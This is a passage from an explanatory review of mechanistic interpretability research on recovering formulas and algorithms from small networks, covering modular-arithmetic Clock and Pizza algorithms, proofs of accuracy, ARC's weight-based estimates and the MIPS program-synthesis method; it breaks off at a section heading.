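Gupta and LaGrow count a formula as recovered only if it matches the original in both structure and numerical output. They study a form of symbolic regression that starts from a fixed tree of operations and uses gradient descent to choose the inputs to each operation. During the search, each input is a weighted blend of options. The procedure then keeps only the option with the largest weight for each input, which leaves a single formula. This formula must have the same structure as the one that generated the data, with each constant within 10⁻⁶ of its true value. It must also have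 a root-mean-square error below 10⁻⁶ on 500 held-out points from a larger region than the training points covered. They require both conditions because formulas with the same structure can compute different functions if their constants differ, and formulas with different structures can give nearly equal values.

Over 5,376 runs, 77% fitted the data well while the formula was still a blend of options, but only 32% still did after the procedure had picked a single option at each point. All of that 32% also met the strict tolerance, so the stricter standard hardly mattered in practice. Agreement is best measured on the finished program, because a blend's good fit may be lost when the procedure picks single options.

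Their results also suggest that a network's outputs may follow a formula even when symbolic regression fails to find one. On one target, recovery rose from 0 of 64 attempts to 64 of 64 with a different tree layout and that layout's usual training settings, although both layouts could express the formula. The 0 in 3,776 result was for formulas with two equally deep branches, which every layout tested could also express.

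This standard is hard to apply to a trained network for two reasons. The smaller one is that root-mean-square error makes little sense for answers mod 7, where 6 and 0 are neighbours, so one counts exact matches for the answers and keeps the error measure for the raw scores. The larger one is that the structural half requires a known correct structure to compare against. Gupta and LaGrow had one because they chose the formulas that generated their data, but a researcher studying a trained network doesn't know the structure of its algorithm. Knowing the target function isn't enough to determine it, as the two routes to f showed. Researchers can build trust in a method by testing it on networks whose program is known in advance, but for any other network the evidence about structure has to come from the network's internals.

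### A transformer that adds, with its edge cases

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, set a stricter standard for small transformers that add whole numbers. They call a model "known-good" if people understand its algorithm and the parts that carry it out and have identified and tested every edge case, and if the model gets at most one answer in a million wrong.

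The edge cases are long chains of carries. In 55555 + 44445 = 100000, the last pair of digits produces a carry and every other pair sums to 9, so the carry runs through all five positions. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it must work out the whole chain before it writes the first digit. An earlier model with one layer got about 99% of sums right but failed on cases like 77778 + 22222. Quirke and colleagues say that a carry runs through all five positions in 0.002% of sums, while a direct count of digit pairs gives 0.0045%. At either rate, a random test of 10,000 sums would probably not include such a sum.

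The researchers' two-layer model handles chains of carries by sorting each pair of digits into three classes. A sum of 10 or more produces a carry, a sum of 8 or less never does, and a sum of 9 produces one only if a carry arrives from the right. Combining the classes across positions determines every carry. They found this algorithm after two earlier hypotheses failed their tests. They then trained seven more models with different seeds and lengths of up to ten digits, and found the same algorithm in all of them.

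They use "verified" to mean supported by strong experimental evidence, which is weaker than proof. They found the three classes in the activations of particular parts of the model and checked each part's role by replacing its output with an average. They only "posit" that the MLP layers then combine the classes.

The accuracy condition is also weaker than it sounds. One error in a million random sums is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate as high as 4.7 per million. Even a rate of one per million would mean 10,000 wrong answers among the 10 billion possible five-digit sums, and all of them could involve long carry chains. This is why the separate condition on edge cases matters. For f, the natural edge cases are inputs where a or b is zero.

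Quirke and colleagues also copied the adder's weights into larger models and trained those on addition and subtraction together. Some of these models reached the same near-perfect accuracy, but the researchers do not call them known-good because they don't fully understand the new algorithm.

### Proofs of accuracy

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used an explanation of a network to prove how accurate it is in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 transformers with different seeds to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, reaching an average accuracy of 99.92%. According to the explanation, the network's single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, and copies what it attends to.

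Running a network on all 16.8 million inputs proves its accuracy, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs. Because attention forms a weighted average, they showed that a network that is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers is also right on inputs that mix them. A proof using this fact takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. Proofs that use the whole explanation take about 2 million operations, but the best of them guarantees only about 70%.

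The guaranteed accuracy is lower than the true accuracy because the proof has to assume the worst-case values for every part of the network the explanation doesn't cover. The gap therefore measures how good the explanation is. Among proofs of the same kind, networks that fit the explanation more closely got tighter guarantees.

When the researchers separately simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern, each error was small. But the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the proof's guarantee worthless. They suspect that in many networks there is no short reason why such errors don't accumulate, which would make this a lasting obstacle.

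These theorems compare a network's outputs with the right answers. The method allows other scoring rules, so in principle it could also prove a lower bound on the network's agreement with a recovered program. For f, this would not save compute, since 343 forward passes take very little, but the proof would grade the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the approach this way, as one that rewards explanations for being both accurate and simple, whatever method produced them. However, the networks in the original study had no MLP layers, and Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into how the networks work.

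### Estimating accuracy from the weights

ARC's test is probably the hardest. An explanation passes only if one can use it to calculate the network's accuracy from the weights, without running the network on sample inputs. ARC believes it more or less fully understands a 32-parameter network in its AlgZoo collection of small networks, but it has not succeeded with a 432-parameter one despite substantial effort.

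ARC's smallest worked example is a recurrent network with 10 parameters that reads two random numbers and has to pick the smaller. From the signs and sizes of the weights, ARC showed that the difference between the two output scores follows six linear formulas, each in its own region of the input space. In four regions the network is always right. In the other two, the score difference is almost exactly proportional to the difference between the inputs, with coefficients that match to about one part in 2,000. The network therefore errs only when its two inputs are nearly equal, on about 1 in 13,000 inputs, which is very close to the error rate ARC measured. This explanation accounts for the network's mistakes as well as its right answers, which the target function alone cannot do.

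For larger networks, an accuracy estimate calculated from the weights has to be at least as close to the true value as one from random sampling that uses the same amount of computing. With 10,000 inputs, sampling estimates an accuracy of 95.3% to within roughly 0.2 percentage points. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy versions of the network.

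ARC also has a stricter measure called surprise accounting, which adds up, in bits, the coincidences that an explanation has to take as given. The 10-parameter case comes to about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing coefficients and 22 for the two near-perfect matches. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits that training needed to select the network, and it thinks this case plausibly qualifies. The measure penalises long lists of exceptions for the same reason as the bit count for the table of errors above.

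The 32-parameter network finds the position of the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by exploiting approximate symmetries in the network's weights. The 432-parameter network does the same task with ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden units do. Some track the largest number so far, and others track the largest with one position left out. Most of the remaining units have too many strong connections for this kind of analysis.

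ARC generalised the idea and built a network by hand that solves the task with 99% accuracy. Like the machines that Omlin and Giles extracted, it is more accurate than the trained network but describes it poorly, since the two must give different outputs on at least 3.7% of inputs. ARC doesn't claim that it is a good description, and calls its own explanation of the trained network incomplete because it doesn't give an adequate estimate of that network's accuracy.

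Since then, progress has mainly been on untrained networks. In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported estimates that beat sampling for wide networks with random weights, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation. The method tracks an approximate probability distribution through the layers, starting from bell curves and adding the simplest corrections. Training can create more complicated patterns that these corrections miss, and ARC expects extending the method to trained networks to be much harder. ARC has also launched a contest on random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, however, mentions progress on trained networks with two layers.

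The challenge to match sampling on the 432-parameter network appears to still be open. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk on 31 August, Hilton (2026) still described the general goal as surprisingly difficult. A network for f with two hidden layers of 32 units would have 1,991 parameters, more than any network in AlgZoo. Its accuracy would be trivial to measure because there are only 343 possible inputs, but calculating it from the weights alone could well be beyond current methods.

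## Reading a formula from the weights of a modular arithmetic network

Two algorithms that give the same answers on every input can still leave different patterns in the weights. For modular arithmetic, researchers had a good idea of what patterns to look for, because the mathematics of the task suggests that the weights might take the form of waves.

A hidden unit in a network that adds two numbers mod 7 has seven weights for the first number, one for each value from 0 to 6. A discrete Fourier transform rewrites these weights as a constant plus three waves, which complete one, two or three cycles over the seven values. Each wave has a strength and a phase (its starting point in the cycle), so the transform replaces seven numbers with seven others and loses no information. If one wave is much stronger than the rest, its frequency, phase and strength summarise all seven weights. With modulus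 113, three numbers would summarise 113 weights. The set of waves is called a basis, and the method depends on choosing a good one.

### The Clock

Choose a whole number k, set w = 2πk/p, and place each number a on a circle at the angle wa. A network can store that position as two coordinates, cos wa and sin wa. With p = 7 and k = 1, the numbers sit around the circle like the hours on a seven-hour clock. Adding two numbers mod 7 then means adding their angles, because a full turn changes nothing. The network has coordinates instead of angles, but two school identities give the coordinates of the sum:

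cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

To score a possible answer c, the network multiplies these by the coordinates of c and adds the results:

score(c) = cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc = cos w(a + b − c)

The coordinates of c don't depend on the input, so they can serve as fixed output weights. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at angle zero, which means that the highest score goes to the c that equals a + b mod p. For a = 2 and b = 3, with p = 7 and k = 1, the scores are:

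| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.901 | −0.223 | 0.623 | 1 | 0.623 |

This is the Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer for addition mod 113. With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from the closest wrong ones. For k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. Trained networks use several frequencies and add up the scores. Mod 7, the frequencies 1, 2 and 3 together give the right answer a score of 3 and every wrong answer −0.5.

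### The Pizza

The Clock has to multiply a function of a by a function of b. A transformer's attention can do this because the input affects how much attention copies from each position. If attention always copies the same amounts, the network can use only sums and ReLU. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that such a network learns a different way to add.

It starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions:

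midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint has the wrong angle, half of w(a + b), and the factor in front can be negative, which flips it to the opposite side of the centre. Absolute values fix both problems. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. (It is exactly cos 2t divided by |cos t| + |sin t|, which always lies between 1 and 1.41.) A network can build an absolute value from two ReLU units, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With t = w(a + b)/2, and a second combination of the same kind for the sine, the scores come out as

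score(c) ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

Zhong and colleagues named this the Pizza algorithm. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which slice of the disc a midpoint falls in.

The formula is the Clock's, multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between a and b. Mod 7 with k = 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for every pair that adds up to 5. The Pizza formula does not:

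| Pair (a, b) | Score of 5 | Score of 4 and 6 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) | 1 | 0.623 | 0.377 |
| (2, 3) | 0.901 | 0.562 | 0.339 |
| (0, 5) | 0.623 | 0.389 | 0.235 |
| (1, 4) | 0.223 | 0.139 | 0.084 |

All four answers are right, though the last is right only by a small margin. On a twelve-hour clock, the method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock. Using several frequencies helps here too, because two numbers that are opposite each other on one circle usually aren't on another.

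### Measuring which one a network uses

Zhong and colleagues compared a network with constant attention to one with ordinary attention, both trained on addition mod 59. For one measure, they compared how a score changes when the first number's position moves slightly with how it changes when the second's does. The two effects should be identical in the Pizza, which uses only the sum of the two positions, but they generally differ in the Clock. The average similarity between the effects was 99.37% with constant attention and 33.36% with ordinary attention.

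Another measure, distance irrelevance, is the typical spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. A low value means that a − b largely determines the score, as it should in the Pizza algorithm. The constant-attention network had a distance irrelevance of 0.17, and the other network had 0.85.

They also kept only one circle at a time in the constant-attention network and compared its scores with both formulas. For each of the three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. A fairly good fit is therefore not enough to identify the algorithm, since a formula for the wrong one can explain three quarters of the variance if it shares most of its terms with the right one. The constant-attention network got 32.8% of sums right with a single circle and 91.4% with three. The ordinary-attention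 network needed only three circles to get every sum right.

Zhong and colleagues traced the calculation in one small network without attention down to individual weights. For the first circle, 44 hidden units performed nearly all of the calculation. The researchers wrote the weighted sum of these units as a function of the two coordinates of the added positions. At angle t on the unit circle, the sum was very close to 8 cos(2t + 2), which doubles the angle as the Pizza algorithm requires, with a harmless phase shift. Removing the network's second ReLU layer left accuracy at 100% and slightly lowered the loss.

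Networks that blended constant and ordinary attention switched fairly sharply from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm as the share of ordinary attention grew. Wider networks switched at a higher share. After several tries, the researchers also found a very wide network with ordinary attention that learned Pizza, so the architecture influences the algorithm but doesn't fully determine it.

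### Whether the Clock exists

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) disputed that there are two algorithms. They downloaded the trained Clock and Pizza networks from the 2023 study, grouped the hidden units by frequency, and examined each group's inputs just before the ReLU. If the Clock network had already multiplied, as the algorithm requires, a group's inputs should lie on a circle. In both networks they filled a disc, and two dimensions captured over 99% of the variance. Both networks also had their strongest activations when a was close to b, a pattern that was supposed to identify the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

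In their explanation, each hidden unit receives roughly cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′), a wave in a plus a wave in b. If the phases φ and φ′ are equal in every unit of a group, the group encodes only the midpoint between the positions of a and b, which gives the disc. If the phases are independent, the group encodes both positions, and the inputs form a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface. The researchers found the torus in networks that receive a and b side by side instead of added together.

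*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a more abstract, common description. A wave with frequency 15 mod 59 repeats about every 3.93 numbers, so a group of units with that frequency narrows the answer down to roughly every fourth number. Groups with other frequencies have other spacings, and only one answer fits them all. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers.

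The two results come from different parts of the network, so they don't contradict each other. A distance irrelevance of 0.85 describes the final scores, while the disc describes the inputs to the hidden units. A network could start from midpoints and still remove most of the dependence on a − b by the end. In that case, the Clock formula would describe the network's scores better than its steps, and a recovered program meant to list those steps should not include an early multiplication.

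### Multiplication as addition of exponents

For multiplication mod 7, the useful circle has six numbers on it. Leave out zero and put the rest in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, in which each number is three times the previous one mod 7. A number's place in this order, counting from 0, is its discrete logarithm:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

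To multiply 4 by 5 mod 7, we add their logarithms, which here are also 4 and 5, to get 9. Dividing 9 by 6 leaves remainder 3. The number with logarithm 3 is 6, which is also the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. Everything said about the Clock applies to these logarithms, with w = 2πk/6.

An analyst who keeps the numbers in their usual order will miss the few frequencies that stand out in a network trained on modular multiplication. Earlier researchers found waves of every frequency in such networks and concluded that multiplication needs them all. *The Discrete-Log Clock* analysed a transformer trained on products of nonzero numbers mod 113, with the numbers both in the usual order and in logarithm order. The frequencies in the embedding, the table that turns each number into coordinates, were almost equally strong in the usual order, but four stood out in logarithm order. The Gini coefficient,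 which is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and near 1 when a single frequency has all the strength, rose from 0.071 to 0.579. None of the 512 hidden units had over 85% of its energy in one frequency in the usual order, while 496 did in logarithm order.

Number theory predicts the flat spectrum, because a wave in logarithm order spreads evenly over all the nonzero frequencies in the usual order. The reverse also holds, apart from the constant term. So the earlier finding was correct, but it reflected the choice of basis as much as the network. The mechanism appeared in about 80% of the seeds tried at modulus 113 and in networks for ten different primes. The paper's evidence consists of patterns in weights and activations, and it doesn't rebuild the network from its waves or intervene on the waves.

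For the running example, ab + c, this suggests looking for logarithm waves in the weights for a and b, and ordinary waves in the weights for c and the output. After multiplying, the network has to convert from one kind to the other, and this conversion can't be sparse because building each wave of one kind requires all the nonconstant waves of the other. Even a tidy network that multiplies and then adds might therefore look messy in the middle. Zero has no logarithm, so the 91 inputs where a or b is zero would need separate treatment.

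In *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), Doshi, He and colleagues built networks of this type by hand. One part of the network computes each product, a softmax function puts nearly all of the weight on a single value, and another part adds the products. Each product is then represented with one entry per possible value, so the order of the numbers no longer matters and the conversion problem goes away. The construction handles some polynomials that standard networks failed to learn in training. It shows that a multiply-then-add network can exist, but a trained network might work differently.

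### Rebuilding a network from ideal waves

A researcher who believes a network's weights are waves can test this by replacing them with perfect waves and checking whether the network still works. Swaroop (2026) did this in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* for networks that add mod 97, with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units. Each network trained on 30% of the 9,409 possible input pairs. The main experiments used 15 seeds, and variations, such as replacing ReLU with other functions, used three.

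The idea comes from *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023), which showed that a sufficiently wide hidden layer with cosine weights can do modular addition perfectly. Swaroop found that the weights in the trained ReLU networks were closer to square waves. The weights for a and b mostly took one of two values, with a few in between where the wave changes sign. In networks trained on correct answers, units with a clear wave had the same dominant frequency in their weights for a, for b and for the output, and their phases satisfied φ_out = φ_a + φ_b almost exactly.

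The extraction has four steps:

1. Apply a Fourier transform to a hidden unit's 97 weights for a and take the strongest frequency.
2. Take a phase each from the weights for a, for b and for the output.
3. Replace all three sets of weights with ideal waves that have this frequency and these phases, with every strength set to 1 and every bias to 0.
4. Do the same for all 256 units, then run the rebuilt network on the pairs held back from training.

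The formula replaces about 74,500 weights with 1,024 numbers, with one frequency and three phases for each unit. The version with square waves for the inputs and cosines for the output worked best overall. For networks trained on error-free data, it got 99.92% of the held-out pairs right, compared with 99.98% for the original networks. The two must therefore agree on at least 99.9% of those pairs, so the recovery is successful by the standard of agreement.

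The phase condition explains why the rebuilt network adds. Swaroop shows that if the weights are cosines and the phases φ_a and φ_b vary evenly and independently from unit to unit, each unit contributes on average 4/(3π²) · cos w(a + b − c) to the score of answer c, which is about 0.135 times the Clock score. Individual units are noisy, but the noise averages out over enough of them. If φ_a and φ_b are equal in every unit instead, the average is 2/(3π) · |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c), which is the Pizza score. The same kind of hidden unit can produce either formula, depending only on how the phases are distributed. This supports the view that Clock and Pizza are more closely related than the 2023 study suggested.

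Training seems to do more than produce phases that satisfy the condition. Networks of the same width that Swaroop built with random phases reached only 98.5%, so the trained networks' frequencies and phases must also fit together better than they would by chance.

### Whether structure comes before generalisation

Swaroop also trained networks on data in which up to 30% of the answers were wrong, and extracted waves at two points: when a network first got 99% of its training examples right, which Swaroop calls saturation, and at the end of training. Saturation came long before the network could generalise. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs, averaged over the 15 seeds.

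| Wrong answers in training data | Trained, at saturation | Rebuilt, at saturation | Trained, at the end | Rebuilt, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00% | 85.2% | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 0.00% | 84.9% | 92.7% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 84.0% | 55.2% | 99.5% |
| 15% | 0.02% | 82.9% | 20.7% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 0.04% | 78.0% | 5.2% | 98.5% |
| 25% | 0.04% | 72.9% | 1.2% | 97.4% |
| 30% | 0.10% | 67.6% | 0.40% | 95.8% |

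The original network gets almost every new sum wrong, but a network built from its frequencies and phases gets 95.8% right. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm already in the network. The same procedure applied to random weights gives an accuracy of about 1/97, which is chance, so the ideal waves alone do not explain the 95.8%.

Most of the rebuilt networks, though, are very poor descriptions of what the trained networks do. In the bottom row, one network is right on 0.40% of the held-out pairs at the end of training and the other on 95.8%, so their answers can match on at most 4.6% of the pairs. The state machines of Omlin and Giles had the same defect on a smaller scale.

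The structure at saturation is also much weaker than one would expect from the 85.2%. Swaroop scores how strongly one frequency dominates a unit's weights, and calls units above 7.5 structured. Random weights score between 2 and 3. In three networks trained on correct answers, about 233 of the 256 units were structured at the end of training. At saturation none were, and the average score was 2.57. All three sets of a unit's weights had the same strongest frequency in only 16% of units, though that is still far more than the roughly one in 2,300 expected by chance with 48 possible frequencies.

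But 16% is only about 41 units. Swaroop's hand-built networks got 19% of sums right with 32 units and 44% with 64, so the matching units are unlikely to explain the 85.2% accuracy by themselves. Many of the other units presumably contain waves with suitable phases that are too weak to dominate, and the extraction amplifies these waves by setting every strength to 1. When Swaroop kept the learned strengths and biases, accuracy at saturation fell from 85.2% to 55.2%, while accuracy at the end of training barely changed.

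So the claim holds in a weaker form than the paper's title might suggest. By the time these networks have memorised their training data, their weights contain information about how to add. It is doubtful that this already amounts to an algorithm, since the networks' answers on new pairs show no sign of it and much of the result comes from the extraction procedure. Zhong and colleagues had seen something similar during training, when a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in a network that ended up using the Clock algorithm. An early pattern may therefore not be a weaker form of the final algorithm.

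The procedure can also fail on a network that adds well. When tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, replaced ReLU, three trained networks averaged 99.6% accuracy on held-out pairs, while the rebuilt networks averaged 0.8%. The phases still followed a rule, but φ_out was often half a turn away from φ_a + φ_b. Swaroop leaves the reason for the failure open. Removing the biases is one likely cause. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), the contributions of pure waves without biases cancel on average for every answer, so the rebuilt network would have no signal left for computing the sum. An analyst who tried only this extraction might have concluded that the tanh networks contain no such structure.

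### Longer sequences and other groups

Waves suit modular addition because of its symmetry, and irreducible representations generalise them to any group. A group is a set of reversible operations that one can chain together, such as additions mod 7 or the rotations and reflections of a triangle. For modular addition, each irreducible representation assigns a number to every operation. Where the order of operations matters, some representations assign matrices instead.

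In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained to output the product of a sequence of group elements. They derived that networks with one hidden layer and near-zero initial weights learn one irreducible representation at a time, in an order that depends on how the elements are encoded. The derivation uses polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU and assumes that units aligned with a representation stay aligned with it.

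The width such a network needs grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. For addition mod 7, the formula from Marchetti and colleagues gives 18 hidden units for two numbers, 48 for three and 16,896 for ten. Over 2,205 training runs on modular addition, the networks' success followed this pattern. Recurrent networks avoid the growth by adding one number at a time. For addition mod 7, the same 18 units would be enough for any length. Deep networks can combine neighbouring pairs in parallel, so the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the length. Marchetti and colleagues constructed these solutions by hand and did not prove that training finds them. They also trained recurrent networks whose weights partly matched the predicted form, with each representation feeding mainly into itself.

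Adding a to a number x, then multiplying by b and adding c, gives b(x + a) + c, which equals bx + (ab + c). As long as b is not zero, f = ab + c is therefore the constant term of a composition in a group with 42 elements, the maps that multiply by one of six nonzero numbers and add one of seven. This group has seven irreducible representations. Six are the logarithm waves, which depend only on the multiplier. The seventh consists of 6 × 6 matrices and contains all the information about the constant term. This seventh representation might therefore be the natural basis for f, rather than either kind of wave, and an analyst who had tried both kinds would have good grounds to try it before giving up. No result so far establishes that a network trained on f would use it.

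### The basis comes from the analyst

In every success described here, researchers knew the task and chose the basis to match. A Fourier transform returns a strongest frequency for any column of numbers, including random ones, so finding a frequency means little until one compares its strength with what random weights give. Reordering the numbers makes it even easier to find a false pattern, because any column of 97 different weights, sorted by size, becomes a smooth curve that a single slow wave fits quite well. The logarithm order is convincing because it comes from the multiplication table and because the same order reveals a regular pattern in hundreds of hidden units.

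Even when the analyst has identified the task correctly, the standard basis often doesn't fit. Zhong and colleagues counted an embedding as circular if its four main components were on average at least 99.5% pure waves. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers with perfect validation accuracy met this standard, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others solved the task with embeddings that lay along lines or more complicated curves, and the study didn't explain most of them.

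Kvinge and colleagues tried to avoid relying on a basis by testing whether networks trained on group operations had learned concepts that mathematicians use. Simple probes could detect whether both inputs belonged to certain subgroups, although the training data contained no such labels. The tests found no sign of the identity element, which leaves every other element unchanged (0 for addition). Accuracy on sums with the identity rose along with accuracy on other sums, and no network could reliably add the identity to an element absent from its training data. The researchers could not say whether the networks had failed to learn the concept or the tests had failed to detect it.

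## Finding formulas for hidden states and layers

For most tasks, unlike modular addition, nobody knows a suitable basis in advance, so researchers have to search for a description. They usually work with activations instead of weights, recording the values that pass through part of the network and looking for a short table or formula that reproduces them.

### Turning hidden states into integers

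Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this search for recurrent networks. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), takes examples of a task and returns Python code, with no human inspection in between. The recurrent network contains two small networks. One computes the new hidden state from the old state and the current input, and the other computes the output from the hidden state. MIPS has five steps:

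1. **Train.** Find the smallest recurrent network that does the task perfectly. MIPS tries five seeds at each size, moves up through the sizes until one seed gets a whole test batch right, and then searches back down for the smallest size that works.
2. **Simplify.** Rewrite the weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs.
3. **Map to integers.** Record the hidden states and assign a set of bits or integers to each cluster of them.
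4. **Tabulate.** List the next state and the output for every combination of state and input. The result is a finite-state machine.
5. **Fit formulas.** Replace the tables with the shortest formulas that reproduce them.

The second step is possible because one can multiply the hidden state by any invertible matrix and adjust the weights to compensate, without changing the network's output. Training from random weights picks one of these equivalent versions more or less at random. MIPS looks for a version with many zeros and ones, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer.

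Simplification makes a large difference to the code extracted from a network that outputs the sum of the last five numbers. Without it, the code has five variables with starting values such as 198 and 483, and update rules such as a = −b + c + 190. With it, each variable passes its value to the next, and the output is the sum of all five.

For the third step, suppose a single hidden unit takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbours are 1.5, 3 and 1.5, all multiples of 1.5, so the values are 1.5k + 0.2 with k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. With several hidden units, the states may form a slanted grid, or lattice, and MIPS applies the same idea to the areas or volumes of the lattice's cells. Real hidden states are noisy, so MIPS counts a small enough remainder as zero. It tries many thresholds and keeps the lattice that gives the shortest description of the data.

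This partly answers Kolen's objection that the observer creates the states, because the gaps between clusters come from the network. The observer still partly chooses the labels. If the pairs (m, n) label the points of a lattice, the pairs (m + n, n) label them equally well. For bits, MIPS tries every way of assigning bit patterns to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Two bits allow 24 assignments and three allow 40,320, but four allow about 21 trillion.

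To fit formulas to integers, MIPS first tries a linear formula with whole-number coefficients. If that fails, it searches by brute force through formulas that use addition, subtraction, multiplication, remainders, absolute values and a few other operations. According to *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), the journal version of the paper, a formula in this search can have at most six symbols and must match 100 data points exactly. If nothing matches, MIPS inserts a placeholder, so the resulting program runs but is wrong.

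### What MIPS solved

The benchmark contained 62 tasks on lists of numbers, such as adding two binary numbers or finding the largest number so far. Michaud and colleagues left out any task that their recurrent networks failed to learn perfectly. MIPS wrote a fully correct program for 32 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model at the time, solved 30 after seeing example lists, with three attempts at each task. Of the 62 tasks, 13 were solved only by MIPS, 11 only by GPT-4 Turbo, and 19 by neither. The comparison dates from January 2024 and doesn't show how current language models would perform.

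For binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of an output bit and a carry bit. The resulting program adds one column at a time with a carry, as people do on paper. Michaud and colleagues used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program is correct for binary numbers of any length. The proof doesn't cover the network they extracted the program from.

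They name two main causes of failure. In some networks, noise or nonlinearity blurs the clusters, so a few entries in the table are wrong. A person might still recognize the rule, but a search that requires an exact match on every point can't find it. In other networks, the hidden state holds continuous quantities, so there is no finite list of states to extract. This happened when the task was to report which number had occurred most often.

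MIPS extracted a program for running sums mod 3 but failed for every modulus from 4 to 8, which is discouraging for the running example, f = (ab + c) mod 7. The lattice finder would fail on a network that places the seven remainders evenly around a circle, because those seven points don't fit on any lattice in the plane. This can't explain every failure, since four or six evenly spaced points do fit on one.

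MIPS handles only recurrent networks, though later work such as the Discrete Transformer applies a similar idea to transformers.

### Proving that an extracted machine is correct

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) asked when a proof about an extracted machine also holds for the network. Their networks are controllers that move over a grid of symbols. At each step, the controller reads a cell, writes a symbol, moves, and updates its hidden state. For each task, they wrote an expert program by hand and trained the controllers on records of what the program read, wrote and did next, but not its internal state.

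Controllers trained on 25 binary additions of numbers with at most three digits could add 5,000-digit numbers, the longest tested. Another controller, with 4,335 parameters, learned to run Turing machines (simple abstract computers) from descriptions written on the grid, including five machines it had not seen in training.

Even such long tests can't establish that a controller is always right. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute, for every pair of such controllers, an input length up to which agreement would guarantee agreement on all inputs. They also built a faulty addition controller that matches the expert on every input of the training lengths but stops too early on longer ones. It has only 14 states, compared with the expert's 11.

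They extract machines in two ways. One links any two recorded hidden states that are closer than a distance ε and treats each connected group as a state of the machine. It then merges machine states until each pair of state and symbol has at most one successor. If it runs into a contradiction, it halves ε and starts again. Omlin and Giles got different machines depending on how finely they divided the activations, whereas here contradictions in the data determine how far ε shrinks. Transitions that never occur in the recordings remain undefined.

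The other method uses a version of the controller whose weights are probabilities of moving from one state to another. Extra training adds the penalty 1 − Σp², which is zero only when one probability is 1 and the rest are 0. The researchers then keep the most probable transition in each case. This reads the machine directly from the weights, but the extra training has changed those weights.

Papazov and colleagues give eight proofs that extracted machines are equivalent to the experts, covering binary and decimal arithmetic and the simulation of Turing machines. Each proof matches the machine's states to stages of the expert's algorithm and shows that every step preserves the match. By induction, the two take the same actions on valid inputs of any length, even if they have different numbers of states. The language model GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and the researchers verified them, using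 a program to check the finite list of transitions.

Extending these guarantees from the machines to the networks takes further assumptions. The method based on distances assumes that no further input would change the extracted graph. In one case the graph stopped changing after 23 runs, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out later changes. The probability version assumes that the hidden state always stays within ε of a pure state, where one entry is 1 and the others are 0. The correct action then scores highest if its lead in a pure state is more than ε + 2ρ, where ρ is the largest rounding error in a score. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, for example, a lead above 0.12 is enough. Mohsenvand's rule for score margins works similarly. However, tests can't prove that the bound on drift holds for runs of every length, although they can provide evidence for it.

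The training data was also unusually informative. It recorded every action of the expert's algorithm, so the controllers only had to learn what to remember between steps. The equivalent for f would be training on worked solutions instead of answers. A network trained only on answers may not contain such a clean machine.

### Fitting a formula to one component

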